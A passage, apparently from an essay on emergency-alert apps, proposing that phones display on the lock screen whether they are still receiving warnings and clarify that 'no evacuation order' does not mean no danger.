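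Slower emergencies leave time for a phone to show whether it is still receiving warnings. An app could contact its server every five minutes and display on the lock screen, "Connected at 4:15. No evacuation order for your location." After two missed contacts in a row, the message should change to "This phone has been unable to receive warnings since 4:15. Check local radio." The user would then learn of a lost connection about ten minutes after the last successful contact. The status should be a line on the screen rather than a notification, which people would soon turn off.

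That line shows only that the connection works. In Turkey it would have shown no problem. The app also has to explain what "no order" means, for instance by adding, "This app passes on county orders. It does not detect fires." Someone who smells smoke then has no reason to wait for the phone, just as someone who feels violent shaking should take cover without waiting for an alert.
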